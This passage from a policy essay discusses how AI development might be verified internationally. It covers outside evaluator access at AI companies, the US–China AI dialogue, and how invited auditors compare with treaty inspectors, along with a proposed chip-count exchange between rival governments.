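Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to the systems that train the models. The evaluators could test whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

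If the companies carry out these promises, some outsiders will see more than most treaty inspectors would need to. But Amodei also wants to block chip sales to China and prevent the theft of American models. Zhao expects that if a safety proposal also protects the American lead, Beijing will judge it by its effect on competition as well as on safety. When Reuters asked about the calls to slow AI development, China's Foreign Ministry criticized "threat narratives" and vicious competition but took no position on a particular plan.

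### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not announced any agreement on inspections. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, alongside a planned channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. The published accounts don't mention visits to data centers.

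Each government can decide what to disclose in these exchanges, so agreeing to a dialogue doesn't show that it is ready for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in 1963, the same year they failed to agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests. American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988. A dialogue may still build the trust that inspections need.

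### Why a chosen auditor is different from a rival's inspector

A government has little reason to give its own companies' secrets to a foreign competitor, since a leak would hurt its own country. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the danger is that the monitor will use what it learns in a future conflict. That danger hardly exists when the monitor is the host government. A Chinese company might dislike Chinese regulators examining its algorithms, but the Chinese armed forces would not have the same reasons to object as they would with American inspectors.

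A company also has more control over an auditor it invites than a government had over inspectors under the INF Treaty. The company can choose an auditor with a reputation to protect, negotiate a contract and sue over a leak. It may be able to end the arrangement if it is voluntary. Under the treaty, a government could object to individual inspectors, but the other side would replace them with more of its own people, and the host could neither sue nor dismiss the government they reported to.

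The European case is a little more informative, because it involves American companies dealing with foreign officials. But the European Union is not America's military rival, and companies accept its rules in order to sell in a large market. They can also avoid those rules by withdrawing a product, whereas a company subject to a treaty inspection could not avoid the inspectors by leaving the Chinese market.

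Domestic regulators and invited evaluators can still help prepare for treaty inspections. They can find out how long a check takes, which records it needs and whether staff can protect unrelated work during a visit. Governments learned similar things from trial inspections at their own chemical plants. These trials can't show how a host would behave when it suspects the visitor of working for an enemy.

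A small exchange of visits between rival governments would provide better evidence. Each government could let a few of the other's experts count the chips in one commercial data hall, using a list prepared beforehand. The experts would leave with only the agreed total. This would reveal much less than a workload check, but both governments would have to decide whom to admit, what equipment to allow and what to do if the count was wrong. American and Soviet experts made similar visits to each other's nuclear test sites before the joint explosions of 1988.
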